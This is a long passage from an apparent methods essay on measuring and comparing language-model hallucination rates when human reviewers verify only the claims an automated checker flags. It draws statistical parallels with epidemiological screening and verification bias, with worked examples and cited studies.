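The specialists in Huang and colleagues' study resisted a checker's mistakes fairly well. When they first saw the checker's reasoning, they had been right and the checker wrong on 23 test claims. They kept their verdict on 19 and switched to the wrong answer on 4. On another 40 claims, they had been wrong and the checker right, and they corrected their verdict on 32. They corrected none of their verdicts on the 16 claims that both had misjudged.

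Hiding the checker's explanation altogether would therefore lose useful information. It is better for reviewers to record a verdict first, then read the explanation and decide whether to revise their verdict. Comparing the two verdicts shows how much the explanation influenced the reviewers. Mixing some accepted claims in with the flagged ones also helps, because reviewers can then no longer assume that every claim they see is suspicious.

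Vague instructions leave reviewers to invent their own standards. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination from 2019 to 2024. Only six gave the annotators' examples, and 27 did not report how often annotators agreed. One set of instructions defined the absence of hallucination as "no stuff that is not factual". Two careful reviewers could easily disagree about whether a rounded number or an exaggeration counts as a hallucination under that definition.

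In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator considered supported. The researchers attribute this to the model applying the category "overstated" more strictly than the annotator did. False alarms were rare in the separate set of claims that the other annotator labelled. Some of GPT-5.2's apparent mistakes may therefore have depended on who reviewed them.

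Evaluators can avoid much of this by writing instructions for borderline cases such as rounding, exaggeration and partly true claims, with an example of each. They should then try the instructions on a small batch of claims, discuss the disagreements and revise the wording before the real review begins.

Reviewers also sometimes let the seriousness of an error affect whether they mark a claim as false. They may accept a patent date that is five years off because the error seems trivial, but reject a slightly wrong drug dose. Both claims are false, so a reviewer who lets small errors pass will undercount errors. Most of the confirmed errors in the cardiology study were near misses, and a lenient reviewer could have cleared a large share of them.

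The simplest remedy is to ask separately whether the claim is false and how much the error matters. OpenAI's grader for ChatGPT's responses classifies errors as major or minor. OpenAI counts both kinds in the share of claims that are false, but only major errors in the share of responses with an error, so the two rates use different definitions of an error.

Niwa and colleagues recorded whether each claim answered the user's question or only added background. For example, one user asked whether calling an ambulance in Japan costs money, and a model answered that it normally does, although it is free. Among the claims that annotators could settle, about 22% were false in each group. However, only a quarter of the claims answered the question, so a single error rate mostly reflects background details.

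### What reviewer error does to a comparison

Even with good procedures, reviewers will make some mistakes. Two numbers describe them. Sensitivity (s) is the share of real errors among the flags that the reviewer confirms, and specificity (t) is the share of wrongly flagged claims that the reviewer clears. If the true flag precision is p, the reviewer will report

observed precision = ps + (1 − p)(1 − t)

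The first term covers the real errors the reviewer confirms, and the second covers the true claims the reviewer calls false. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for models that grade answers as correct or incorrect.

Suppose the true flag precision is 0.60 for model A and 0.50 for model B, and the reviewer has a sensitivity s of 0.9 and a specificity t of 0.8. The observed precision is then 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62 for A and 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55 for B. Both figures are too high, and the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.07, but A still ranks above B. In general, if s and t are the same for both models, the observed gap equals the true gap multiplied by s + t − 1, so the models keep their order as long as this factor is positive.

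An evaluator who knows s and t can also recover the true precision by solving the formula for p:

p = (observed precision + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

For model A, this gives (0.62 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.60. Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The verified error rate, however, can rank two models wrongly even when the reviewer is equally error-prone on both. Suppose each model makes 1,000 claims. The checker raises 100 flags on model A, of which 50 are right, and 80 on model B, of which 52 are right, so B has slightly more real errors among its flags. The same reviewer as before will confirm about 55 errors for A (45 real and 10 mistaken) and about 52 for B (46.8 real and 5.6 mistaken). A now looks worse because it had more wrongly flagged claims for the reviewer to misjudge. This reversal is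 possible only because the models are so close, but close comparisons need careful measurement.

Reviewers can distort the comparison more if they treat the models differently. Suppose a reviewer distrusts model B and is quicker to judge its claims as hallucinations. The reviewer's sensitivity is still 0.9 for both models, but the specificity is 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
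| True flag precision | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Observed, with the same reviewer error for both | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Observed, with a reviewer who distrusts B | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The order has reversed, although the reviewer's average specificity is still 0.8. Reviewers should therefore not know which model wrote a claim. In *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a study of AI-written weather reports, three meteorologists judged the same 100 claims without knowing which model, if any, had written them. Evaluators should also shuffle the models' claims together, so that a reviewer who becomes tired or more lenient during the day affects both models equally.

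Hiding the models' names does not guarantee equal treatment, because one model's mistakes may be harder to recognise. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. But two models acting as judges rated Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points below Qwen, because both were much worse at judging Gemma's answers.

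Correcting both scores with one shared estimate of the judge's errors made the result worse, and Gemma appeared 33 or 22 points behind. When Fiedler used a different correction method, with separate human labels for each model, Gemma came out ahead, but its estimated lead of 13 to 15 points was about three times the true one. Very poor judging is therefore hard to correct, even with good data on the judge's mistakes.

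Evaluators should measure s and t separately for each model, using flagged claims whose truth they have established with extra care. This can take many claims. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a judge recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Narrowing the uncertainty in a single model's score to ten percentage points takes about 200 human-labelled examples, however many answers the judge grades. Detecting a difference of a few points in flag precision between two models would take considerably more.

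## What verified flags reveal about a model's error rate

An evaluator cannot calculate a model's error rate from verified flags alone, because some of the accepted claims may also be false. They can sometimes calculate the ratio of two models' error rates without knowing either rate. The calculations below assume that the reviewer's verdicts are correct.

### Two ways to split the same count

Suppose a model makes N claims, the checker flags F of them, and the reviewer confirms V of the flags. The verified error rate is V/N, which is the product of two quantities the evaluator can observe:

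y = V/N = (F/N) × (V/F) = flag rate × p

The flag rate is the share of all claims that the checker flags, and p is flag precision. The checker flagged three of the eight claims in the Marwick paragraph, and one of those three was false, so y = 3/8 × 1/3 = 1/8.

The same rate is also the product of two quantities that the evaluator cannot observe. If E is the number of false claims in the text, then

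y = V/N = (V/E) × (E/N) = r × h

The checker caught one of the two false claims about Marwick, and two of the eight claims were false, so y = 1/2 × 1/4, which is again 1/8.

The evaluator therefore knows y, the product of the checker's recall and the model's error rate, but neither number separately. If y is 2%, the error rate could be 2% with a checker that catches every error, 4% with one that catches half of them, or 20% with one that catches a tenth. Verifying more flags makes the estimate of y more precise but does not help the evaluator tell which of these error rates is right.

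Verified flags set only wide limits on a model's error rate. The rate is at least the share of all claims that the reviewer confirmed as errors. It could be as high as the share that the reviewer did not clear, because any unflagged claim might also be false. If the checker flags 40 of 1,000 claims, and the reviewer confirms 20 as errors and clears the other 20, the error rate could be anywhere from 2% to 98%.

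Basketball has a similar problem with fouls that referees miss. The NBA, the main American league, reviews every call in the last two minutes of close games but lists only the non-calls its reviewers consider important. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Missed Fouls under Selective Review*, counted 591 correct foul calls and 170 listed missed fouls in 223 games. The referees therefore called at most 591 of 761 fouls, or 78%. Any unlisted missed foul would lower this share, to 68% if the league listed only 60% of missed fouls. The lowest share consistent with the data was about 2%, which is too low to be a useful lower bound. An evaluator who verifies only flags has less information than the league, with no list of missed errors, and so cannot rule out even 100% recall.

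### The ratio between two models

For two models, A and B, dividing one verified error rate by the other gives

y_A / y_B = (r_A / r_B) × (h_A / h_B)

If the checker catches the same share of each model's errors, r_A / r_B is 1, so the ratio of the verified error rates equals the ratio of the true error rates.

Suppose each model makes 10,000 claims. The checker raises 200 flags on model A, of which the reviewer confirms 100, and 125 flags on model B, of which the reviewer confirms 50. The verified error rates are 1.0% and 0.5%. The true rates depend on the checker's recall:

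| Recall for both models | Error rate of A | Error rate of B | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2 | 0.5 points |
| 50% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 2 | 1.0 point |
| 20% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 2 | 2.5 points |

Model A's error rate is twice model B's in every row, but the difference between the two rates varies fivefold. An evaluator can therefore tell that A makes errors twice as often, but not how many errors a user would avoid by switching to B. Someone deciding whether either model is safe enough to use also needs the actual rates.

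In this example, flag precision is 50% for model A and 40% for model B. The difference doesn't distort the comparison, because the reviewer has already removed the false alarms. Comparing unverified flags would have given a ratio of 200 to 125, or 1.6.

Epidemiologists encounter the same distortion when they count illnesses from imperfect medical records. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies* gives an example with two groups of 5,000 people, in which 10% of one and 5% of the other have a medical event. The records capture 90% of the real events and wrongly register an event for 5% of the people without one. They therefore show about 675 events in the first group and 463 in the second, a ratio of 1.46 instead of 2. Checking each recorded event would leave 450 and 225 real ones, which restores the ratio of 2 even though a tenth of the real events in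 each group are still missing.

Green (1983), in *Use of predictive value to adjust relative risk estimates*, worked out how to make this kind of correction from the share of recorded disease cases that are real, which is equivalent to flag precision. Brenner and Gefeller (1993), in *Use of the positive predictive value to correct for disease misclassification*, described a method that requires checking only a sample of the recorded cases in each group. The false-alarm rate may differ between the groups, but the records must capture the same share of real cases in both. The same reasoning supports comparing models on verified flags, and the main condition is that flagging must catch the same share of each model's false claims.

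### Two checkers on one text

An evaluator can also use verified flags to compare two checkers. If both read the same text, they face the same set of errors, so the error rate h is identical for both and cancels:

y₁ / y₂ = (r₁ × h) / (r₂ × h) = r₁ / r₂

If a reviewer verifies every flag from two checkers run on the same text and confirms 60 errors from one and 40 from the other, the first checker has 1.5 times the recall of the second. This is true regardless of how many errors either checker missed, because recall divides both counts by the same total number of errors in the text.

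Medical researchers use this result to compare screening tests. A test's sensitivity, the share of people with a disease who test positive, corresponds to checker recall. Measuring it directly would mean giving everyone a definitive examination, but doctors cannot ethically take biopsies from healthy-looking people who tested negative. Pepe and Alonzo showed in 2001 how to analyse the factors that affect relative sensitivity when researchers follow up only positive tests. They compared the problem to a case-control study, which recruits people with and without a disease. Such a study can estimate how much a risk factor raises the chance of getting the disease, even though it cannot measure how common the disease is.

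*Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives a hypothetical example in which 82 patients have both a CT and an MRI scan for lung cancer. Doctors take biopsies from the 61 patients with at least one positive scan and find 35 cancers. Nobody knows how many of the other 21 patients have cancer, but the two extreme cases are easy to calculate:

| | CT | MRI | Ratio |
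|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 26 | 23 | 1.13 |
| Sensitivity if none of the 21 has cancer | 74% | 66% | 1.13 |
| Sensitivity if all 21 have cancer | 46% | 41% | 1.13 |

CT detected 13% more of the cancers than MRI did, whatever happened to the unexamined patients. How good either scan is remains unknown.

Checking mainly the flagged items inflates recall, much as the incomplete lists of errors described earlier do. *VERIFICATION BIAS* (Alonzo, 2014) gives the example of 1,000 people who take a test for a disease that 100 of them have. The test is positive for 170 people, including 80 of the 100 who are ill. If doctors examine everyone who tests positive but only a tenth of those who test negative, they will find about 2 of the 20 missed cases. The test then appears to detect 80 of 82 cases, or 98%, when it actually detects 80%. Precision is unaffected, because doctors examine all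 170 people who tested positive and find that 80 of them, or 47%, are ill.

A checker with higher recall may also raise more false alarms. *Comparing dichotomous screening tests* (Chock, Irwig and colleagues, 1997) measures this trade-off as the number of extra false positives for each extra case detected. If the checker with 60 confirmed errors raised 140 false alarms and the one with 40 raised 60, the first checker raised four extra false alarms for each additional error it found. This ratio would be different on a text with a different error rate.

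The result applies only to the ratio of recalls. Scores that treat every unflagged claim as true can still rank checkers wrongly. *Reducing decision errors in the paired comparison of the diagnostic accuracy* (Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues, 2013) describes this problem in cancer screening trials, where researchers often assume that unexamined participants are healthy. The cases that both tests missed can then distort one test's overall accuracy score more than the other's, so the worse test may appear better.

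### Two models and one checker

When two checkers read the same outputs, the unknown error rate cancels from the comparison because it is the same for both. When one checker reads two models' outputs, recall must cancel instead. But the checker's recall on model A's errors, r_A, may not equal its recall on model B's errors, r_B, because the models make different errors.

For example, model A might mostly get dates wrong, while model B invents plausible details about people's lives. A checker that catches 80% of wrong dates and 40% of invented details would find about twice as many errors in model A's text even if both models had the same error rate.

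Medical trials can sometimes make a disease equally common in two groups, even when its prevalence is unknown, by assigning people at random. *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* (van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof, 2021) discusses trials in which one group receives a new test and the other the standard one. It credits Schatzkin and colleagues with showing that, if the groups are the same size and the disease is equally common in both, the ratio of detected cases estimates the ratio of the tests' sensitivities. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, but dropouts can make them differ again. In one cervical screening trial, more women withdrew when a clinician had to take the sample than when they could take it themselves, and those who withdrew may have been at higher risk.

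Van de Ven and colleagues propose a method that can be used even when the disease is more common in one group. Everyone who tests positive on one test also takes the other, and the researchers compare how many of each test's confirmed cases the other test also detects. They still have to assume that each test has the same sensitivity in both groups. A comparison of language models needs a similar assumption, which is harder to defend because random assignment cannot make two models' errors alike, and giving them the same prompts only makes the topics similar.

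An evaluator can calculate how much the checker's recall would have to differ between two models to reverse their ranking. If model A's verified error rate is twice model B's, A's true error rate is also higher unless the checker's recall is more than twice as high for A as for B. If the ratio were only 1.1, an 11% higher recall for A would reverse the ranking.

### How much checking the flags save

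Despite this uncertainty, flags can save reviewers a lot of time. To find 100 errors by checking claims at random, a reviewer needs to check about 100/h claims, where h is the error rate, or 10,000 claims if h is 1%. To find 100 errors among flagged claims, the reviewer needs to check about 100/p claims, where p is the flag precision, or 200 claims if p is 50%. At five minutes per claim, using flags reduces the work from about 830 hours to 17.

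The reviewer therefore does p/h times less work, or 50 times less in this example. Because flag rate × p = r × h, this factor also equals recall divided by the flag rate. A checker saves the most time when it catches many of the errors but flags few claims.

The checker has to read more text than a reviewer checking at random would. If it catches half of the errors, it needs to read about 20,000 claims to find 100 of them. This is usually worthwhile when the checker is a program, since running it costs much less than a reviewer's time.

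Reviewing only flagged claims also saves a lot of time when comparing models. As calculated earlier, distinguishing error rates of 1.1% and 0.8% requires reviewing about 16,400 random claims from each model, which takes roughly 2,700 hours in total. Suppose a checker catches half of each model's errors and half of its flags are correct. The verified error rates are then 0.55% and 0.40%, and the same formula gives about 33,000 claims per model. The checker has to process all of these, but the reviewer only has to verify about 630 flags in total, which takes around 50 hours.

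A random sample, however, also gives an estimate of each model's error rate, without any assumption about a checker.

### How precise the ratio is

Chance also affects how many errors the reviewer confirms. Suppose the reviewer confirms 100 errors for model A and 50 for model B, from equal numbers of claims. When errors are rare and independent, the standard error of the natural logarithm of the ratio is approximately

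√(1/V_A + 1/V_B) = √(1/100 + 1/50) ≈ 0.173

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction on the logarithmic scale. On the ordinary scale, this means dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.173), or about 1.4. The estimated ratio is 2.0, with an interval from about 1.4 to 2.8. The width of the interval depends mainly on the number of confirmed errors:

| Confirmed errors, A and B | Ratio | 95% interval |
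|---|---|---|
| 20 and 10 | 2.0 | 0.9 to 4.3 |
| 100 and 50 | 2.0 | 1.4 to 2.8 |
| 1,000 and 500 | 2.0 | 1.8 to 2.2 |

If an evaluator confirms only 20 errors from one model and 10 from another, they cannot rule out that the models are equally accurate, even if each model made a million claims.

Screening trials need many participants for the same reason. *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* describes a trial that followed up only women with at least one positive test. The researchers expected 0.8% of women to have the disease and three-quarters to attend follow-up. They calculated that they needed more than 25,500 women for a 90% chance of detecting an increase in sensitivity from 60% to 80%. That many women would yield only about 150 cases to compare.

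The intervals in the table are too narrow if errors cluster within responses. A model that confuses Marwick with another chemist may get her birthplace, university and employer wrong in the same answer. These count as three errors but come from one mistake. If errors always came in groups of four, 100 and 50 errors would carry about as much information as 25 and 12.5 independent ones, and the interval would widen to between 1.0 and 3.9.

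An evaluator can allow for this by resampling whole responses instead of separate claims. A program draws responses at random, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as the original data, and then calculates the ratio. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Guan and Zhou did this with whole basketball games and got an interval of 74% to 81% around their figure of 78%. If both models answered the same prompts, the program should draw prompts and keep the two answers to each prompt together.

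None of these intervals accounts for differences in recall between models. If the checker catches a larger share of one model's errors than of another's, the comparison is biased, and collecting more data narrows the interval without removing the bias.

### Errors in AI-written papers

*Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this method to compare how often AI systems make false statements when writing scientific papers. It tested coding agents, which are language models that can read and write files and run programs, by having them reconstruct 51 recent papers in machine learning and related fields. For each paper, an agent received a summary (463 words on average), the figures and tables, the reference list and, where available, the code. The agent then wrote the full paper, which the researchers compared with the original.

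The researchers looked for errors in two stages. GPT-5.4 first extracted the verifiable claims from each section except the conclusion and sorted them into three groups. Supported claims appeared in the original paper or followed from it, neutral claims were reasonable additions that did not conflict with it, and contradictory claims conflicted with something specific in it. GPT-5.4 also rated each contradiction as major or minor. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, then checked every contradictory claim against the original text, figures, tables and code, and could reclassify it as supported or neutral.

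The main results count the major contradictions that remained after the second stage:

| Agent | Model | Major contradictions per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5 | 10.2 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 3.0 |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4 | 12.0 |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 10.4 |
| Claude Code, team of agents | Sonnet 4.6 | 9.8 |

Papers from Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had, on average, about 3.5 times as many confirmed errors as papers from Codex with GPT-5.4, and had more in every section. But they scored higher on presentation, at 3.86 out of 5 compared with 3.59.

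The researchers then checked 97 of the remaining contradictions by hand and found that 96% were genuine. They did not measure recall, because finding every hallucination would have taken too much work, and they argue that "evaluating precision alone provides a reliable basis for model comparison". But their comparison also depends on the number of errors per paper, because precision doesn't measure how many errors a model made. High precision means those counts contain few false alarms, though the two stages may have caught a larger share of one agent's errors than another's.

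The 96% precision combines flags from papers by GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, so precision could differ somewhat between the models. Such differences are unlikely to reverse the largest gap, between Claude Code's 10.4 contradictions per paper and Codex's 3.0, because Claude Code's precision would have to be less than 29% of Codex's. Chance is also unlikely to explain the gap. If each average covers all 51 papers, the totals are roughly 530 and 150 errors. If errors are independent, the interval for the ratio is about 2.9 to 4.2. Clustering would widen the interval, but probably not enough to include 1.

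Unequal recall is harder to rule out. An error goes uncounted if GPT-5.4 fails to flag it or Claude Code wrongly clears it, so recall here is the share of errors that are both flagged and confirmed. GPT-5.4 wrote the papers with the fewest confirmed errors, and when checking them it may have missed the same kinds of mistakes it made when writing them. Sonnet 4.6 may likewise have cleared too many errors in its own papers, which would have made Claude Code look better.

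Codex with GPT-5.4 could have made more errors than Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 only if recall was at least 3.5 times as high for Claude Code's errors, for example 90% against 25%. A difference that large seems unlikely, though the study did not test for it. The ranking of these two agents is therefore fairly credible, but the exact ratio of their errors is not. If recall was 80% for Claude Code and 60% for Codex, the true ratio would be 2.6 instead of 3.5.

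The smaller differences do not support any ranking. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had 10.4 errors per paper and Codex with GPT-5 had 10.2, a gap that chance or a slight difference in recall could easily explain.

Equal recall is a more reasonable assumption when the same model does the same task under different conditions. On 12 of the papers, Miyai and colleagues also tried longer summaries, averaging 1,492 words. Confirmed errors fell from 9.8 to 2.3 per paper for Sonnet 4.6 and from 8.8 to 5.8 for Sonnet 4. The writer, the checker and the original papers were the same in each comparison, so there is less reason to expect recall to change. Recall could still have fallen if the longer summaries mostly prevented obvious errors and left the subtle ones, and the real improvement would then be smaller than the measured one.

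## When precision alone puts models in the right order

Miyai and colleagues reported the number of errors per paper as well as the precision of their flags. Suppose a report gives only the precision, and reviewers confirmed 68% of the flags on model A and 51% of those on model B. Nobody can tell from this which model is better, though many readers would guess A because higher precision sounds better. If the checker raised 25 flags on A and 400 on B in the same amount of text, reviewers confirmed 17 errors for A and 204 for B. If it raised 400 on A and 25 on B, they confirmed 272 errors for A and about 13 for B.

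Precision can still rank the models correctly in three cases: when reviewers verify every claim, when each model receives the same number of flags, and when the checker behaves the same way on both models. In the last two cases, higher flag precision means the model hallucinates more.

### Verifying every claim

An evaluator who verifies every claim, or a random sample of all claims, does not need a checker, so checker recall does not matter. Precision here means factual precision, which is one minus the error rate, so higher is better.

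OpenAI's production-traffic chart compares models on the average correctness of their claims, as graded by a language model. It puts factual precision at 87.3% for o3 and 87.1% for GPT-4o, but people disagreed with the grader too often for such a small gap to rank the two models. Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes, also compares models on average correctness.

A sample has to come from all the claims. Verifying a random sample of flags, as Miyai and colleagues did with 97 contradictions, gives an estimate of flag precision but no information about the accepted claims.

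### Giving each model the same number of flags

An evaluator can instead have the checker flag a fixed number of claims, such as the 20 most suspicious in every 1,000. If two models make 10,000 claims each, each receives 200 flags. Suppose reviewers confirm 120 of model A's flags and 80 of model B's. Flag precision is then 60% and 40%, and the verified error rates are 1.2% and 0.8%. The ratio is 1.5 in both cases, because with K flags per N claims

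y = p × K/N

and K/N is the same for both models. A has the higher precision because reviewers found more errors in its text.

Search-engine researchers use a similar measure called precision at k, the share of the first k results that are relevant. Craswell (2018) explains in *Precision-Oriented Effectiveness Measures* that such measures can be used to test search engines on collections so large that finding every relevant document would be impractical. According to Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, precision at k is the least stable of the common measures, and it averages badly across searches because it depends strongly on how many relevant documents exist. If there are only 8 relevant documents, even a perfect search engine reaches only 40% in its first 20 results.

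That dependence is a nuisance when comparing search engines but useful when comparing language models. A perfect checker that must flag 20 claims reaches 40% precision on a text with 8 errors and 20% on a text with 4, so its precision reflects the number of errors.

Precision alone stops putting models in the right order when there are more errors than flags. If one text has 40 errors and another has 20, a perfect checker limited to 20 flags reaches 100% precision on both. Precision is still proportional to the verified error rate, but the checker has caught only half of the errors in the first text and all of them in the second. The number of flags should therefore be well above the number of errors the evaluator expects.

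An upper limit on the number of flags is not enough, because some checkers will use less of it than others. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, asked five language models to report up to five serious problems in each of 245 withdrawn papers. Two other model runs, one of Gemini 2.5 Pro and one of o3, judged each report, and a problem counted as real only if both agreed. The results for three of the checkers were:

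| Checker | Problems reported per paper | Precision | Confirmed problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.6 | 36.4% | 149 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.3 | 35.2% | 293 |
| o3 | 4.8 | 29.5% | 350 |

Ranking these checkers by precision reverses their ranking by confirmed problems. They all read the same papers, so a checker with more confirmed problems is better. The judges may have favoured reports from their own models, but Claude also reported far fewer problems.

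By contrast, the four search methods in the cardiology study by Masimov and colleagues raised similar numbers of flags on the same answers. The methods ranked in the same order by precision as by number of confirmed errors.

### The odds formula

Usually the number of flags varies from model to model. Precision can still rank the models if the checker behaves alike on both.

Out of N claims, the checker correctly flags rhN false ones and mistakenly flags f(1 − h)N true ones. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds that a flag is right. The odds of a share x are x/(1 − x), so a share of 75% corresponds to odds of 3. N cancels, which leaves

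p/(1 − p) = (r/f) × h/(1 − h)

or, more briefly, odds(p) = (r/f) × odds(h).

Doctors use the same formula to work out how likely a patient is to have a disease after a positive test. They call r/f the positive likelihood ratio (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016, *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*).

*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) provides real numbers for the formula. It tested a detector that scores answers using a language model's internal activity. At one setting, the detector flagged 56.9% of wrong answers and 29.7% of correct ones, so r/f was about 1.9. The test set had three wrong answers for every correct one, so odds(h) was 3. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 5.7, or a precision of 85.2%.

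This precision is high mostly because many of the answers were wrong. The detector flags nearly a third of correct answers, and if only 2% of the answers had been wrong, the same r and f would have given a precision of about 4%.

When r/f is the same for two models, it cancels from the comparison:

odds(p_A) / odds(p_B) = odds(h_A) / odds(h_B)

The model with the higher flag precision therefore has the higher error rate. When errors are rare, the ratio of the odds is also close to the ratio of the error rates.

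Flag precision can sometimes rank models correctly when verified error rates do not, because it only needs the ratio r/f to be the same for each model, where r is the share of errors the checker catches and f is the share of true claims it flags. Suppose model A has an error rate of 2% and model B has an error rate of 3%, but B writes longer answers and the checker runs out of searches halfway through them. The checker might catch 50% of A's errors and flag 1% of A's true claims, but catch 25% of B's errors and flag 0.5% of B's true claims, so r/f is 50 for both. The verified error rates are then 1.0% for A and 0.75% for B, which wrongly makes B look better. Flag precision is 51% for A and 61% for B, which correctly shows that B is worse.

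### A worked example and how it fails

Suppose models A and B each make 10,000 claims, and 4% of A's and 2% of B's are false. The checker flags half of each model's false claims and 1% of its true ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 400 | 200 |
| Errors flagged | 200 | 100 |
| True claims flagged | 96 | 98 |
| Total flags | 296 | 198 |
| Flag precision | 68% | 51% |
| Verified error rate | 2.0% | 1.0% |

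These are the two precisions from the start of the section. A has the higher precision because it makes twice as many errors for the checker to find, while the number of false alarms is about the same for both models.

Someone who knew only the two precisions, and that r/f was equal for both models, could also estimate the size of the difference. The precisions convert to odds of about 2.08 for A and 1.02 for B, a ratio of 2.04, close to the true ratio of 2. Dividing one precision by the other gives only 1.3.

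Now suppose that A writes more unusual but true claims, for example about little-known people, and the checker often flags them by mistake. The checker's false-alarm rate rises to 3% for A and stays at 1% for B. The checker now raises 288 false alarms on A, for a total of 488 flags, and A's precision falls to 41%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 200 | 100 |
| True claims flagged | 288 | 98 |
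| Flag precision | 41% | 51% |
| Verified error rate | 2.0% | 1.0% |

Precision now makes B look worse, although A still makes twice as many errors. The order reverses once A's false-alarm rate is slightly more than double B's. The verified error rates stay the same because the reviewers clear the extra false alarms.

Something similar may have happened in *MAM-AI*, where the detector's precision ranged from 0.36 to 0.57 across arms. If r/f had been equal in every arm, the odds of a hallucination would have been about 2.4 times as high in the arm with the highest precision as in the arm with the lowest. But the detector also tended to fail incomplete answers and refusals, so an arm with more refusals could have had lower precision without having fewer hallucinations. The study's main figure avoids this problem because it counts only confirmed hallucinations.

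The ratio r/f can also vary with the questions. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) set a detector to flag no more than 30% of correct answers. The detector caught 66% of errors on one set of questions, 69% on another and 88% on a third. If it flagged close to 30% of correct answers each time, r/f ranged from 2.2 to 2.9. Even with an error rate of 20% on every set, flag precision would still range from 35% to 42%. Giving both models the same questions removes this variation, but r/f can still differ because the models answer differently.

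Medical tests can vary even more. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite an exercise test for heart disease whose likelihood ratio was 3.8 in people with high blood pressure and 17.0 in those with lower blood pressure. They also simulated a test based on a measurement such as blood sugar, where people close to the cut-off are the easiest to misclassify. In one simulation, the likelihood ratio rose as the disease became rarer, because fewer healthy people were near the cut-off.

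If a better language model makes fewer errors and its true claims also look less doubtful, the checker's false-alarm rate will fall along with the error rate. Flag precision will then fall by less than the formula predicts for a constant r/f, and it could rise.

*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) describes a related mistake in research on police searches. Researchers compare hit rates, the share of searches that find something, and take a lower hit rate for one group as a sign that police search its members on weaker evidence. In a hypothetical example, police search blue drivers when the chance of guilt is at least 25% and red drivers when it is at least 30%. Blue drivers still have the higher hit rate, because police can more easily tell which of them are likely guilty. A hit rate, like flag precision, depends on how easy the two kinds of case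 are to tell apart as well as on the quantity researchers want to compare.

### Checkers built for high precision

Many evaluators make the checker stricter to avoid false alarms. This saves reviewers time but makes precision less useful for comparing models. When the false-alarm rate f is zero, every flag is right, so precision is 100% whatever the model's error rate.

The table below shows three checkers applied to the same two models, A and B, whose error rates are 4% and 2%. The middle row is the original worked example.

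| Checker | r | f | Precision, A and B | Confirmed errors, A and B | Flags to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 10% | 25% and 14% | 320 and 160 | 2,420 |
| Medium | 50% | 1% | 68% and 51% | 200 and 100 | 494 |
| Strict | 30% | 0.01% | 99% and 98% | 120 and 60 | 182 |

With the strict checker, reviewers would expect to find about one false alarm for each model. If by chance they found two for A and none for B, the precisions would be 98% and 100%, and their order would reverse. The confirmed errors still show that A makes about twice as many mistakes, with a 95% interval for the ratio of about 1.5 to 2.7.

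The lenient checker gives a narrower interval, about 1.7 to 2.4, but reviewers have to verify 13 times as many flags. At five minutes per flag, this takes about 200 hours instead of 15. A strict checker is therefore often a good choice for comparing models on confirmed errors, as long as it catches the same share of each model's errors.

*HalluPeer* (2026) shows how large the trade-off can be. Annotators had found hallucinations in 20 of 1,161 real peer reviews of scientific papers. A version of Qwen3-32B trained for the task flagged 272 reviews, including all 20, so its precision was about 7%. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 of the 20 and flagged only 0.3% of the other reviews, or about three, so its precision was about 85%. With Claude, people would have about 250 fewer reviews to read but would miss three that contain hallucinations.

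Other checkers miss more errors. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) reports a precision of 95.1% for a detector of invented figures, but the detector missed 46.6% of the errors that annotators agreed on. Of its 34 misses, 32 came from one group of test conditions, usually where a text gave a bare amount such as "3.3 billion". The detector would therefore undercount errors mainly in that group, which its precision doesn't show.

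Requiring several checkers to agree can also raise precision. Of the 160 distinct claims flagged in the cardiology study, 59 (37%) were real errors. Keeping only the claims flagged with at least three of the four search methods would raise precision to 51% but lose 21 of the 59 errors.

When a language model checks the claims, the threshold for flagging one is often set by a sentence in its instructions. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check four models' recall of past events in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*. They told it to flag a claim only if it was highly confident, to accept the claim when in doubt, and to treat a mistaken correction as worse than a missed error.

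They also instruct the grader to flag dates that are wrong by months or years, but not by days. Under these rules, the grader should not flag the paper's opening example of imprecise memory, in which a model dates an Emmy ceremony to September 22 instead of September 15. A similarly cautious grader could leave many of the near misses in the cardiology study unflagged.

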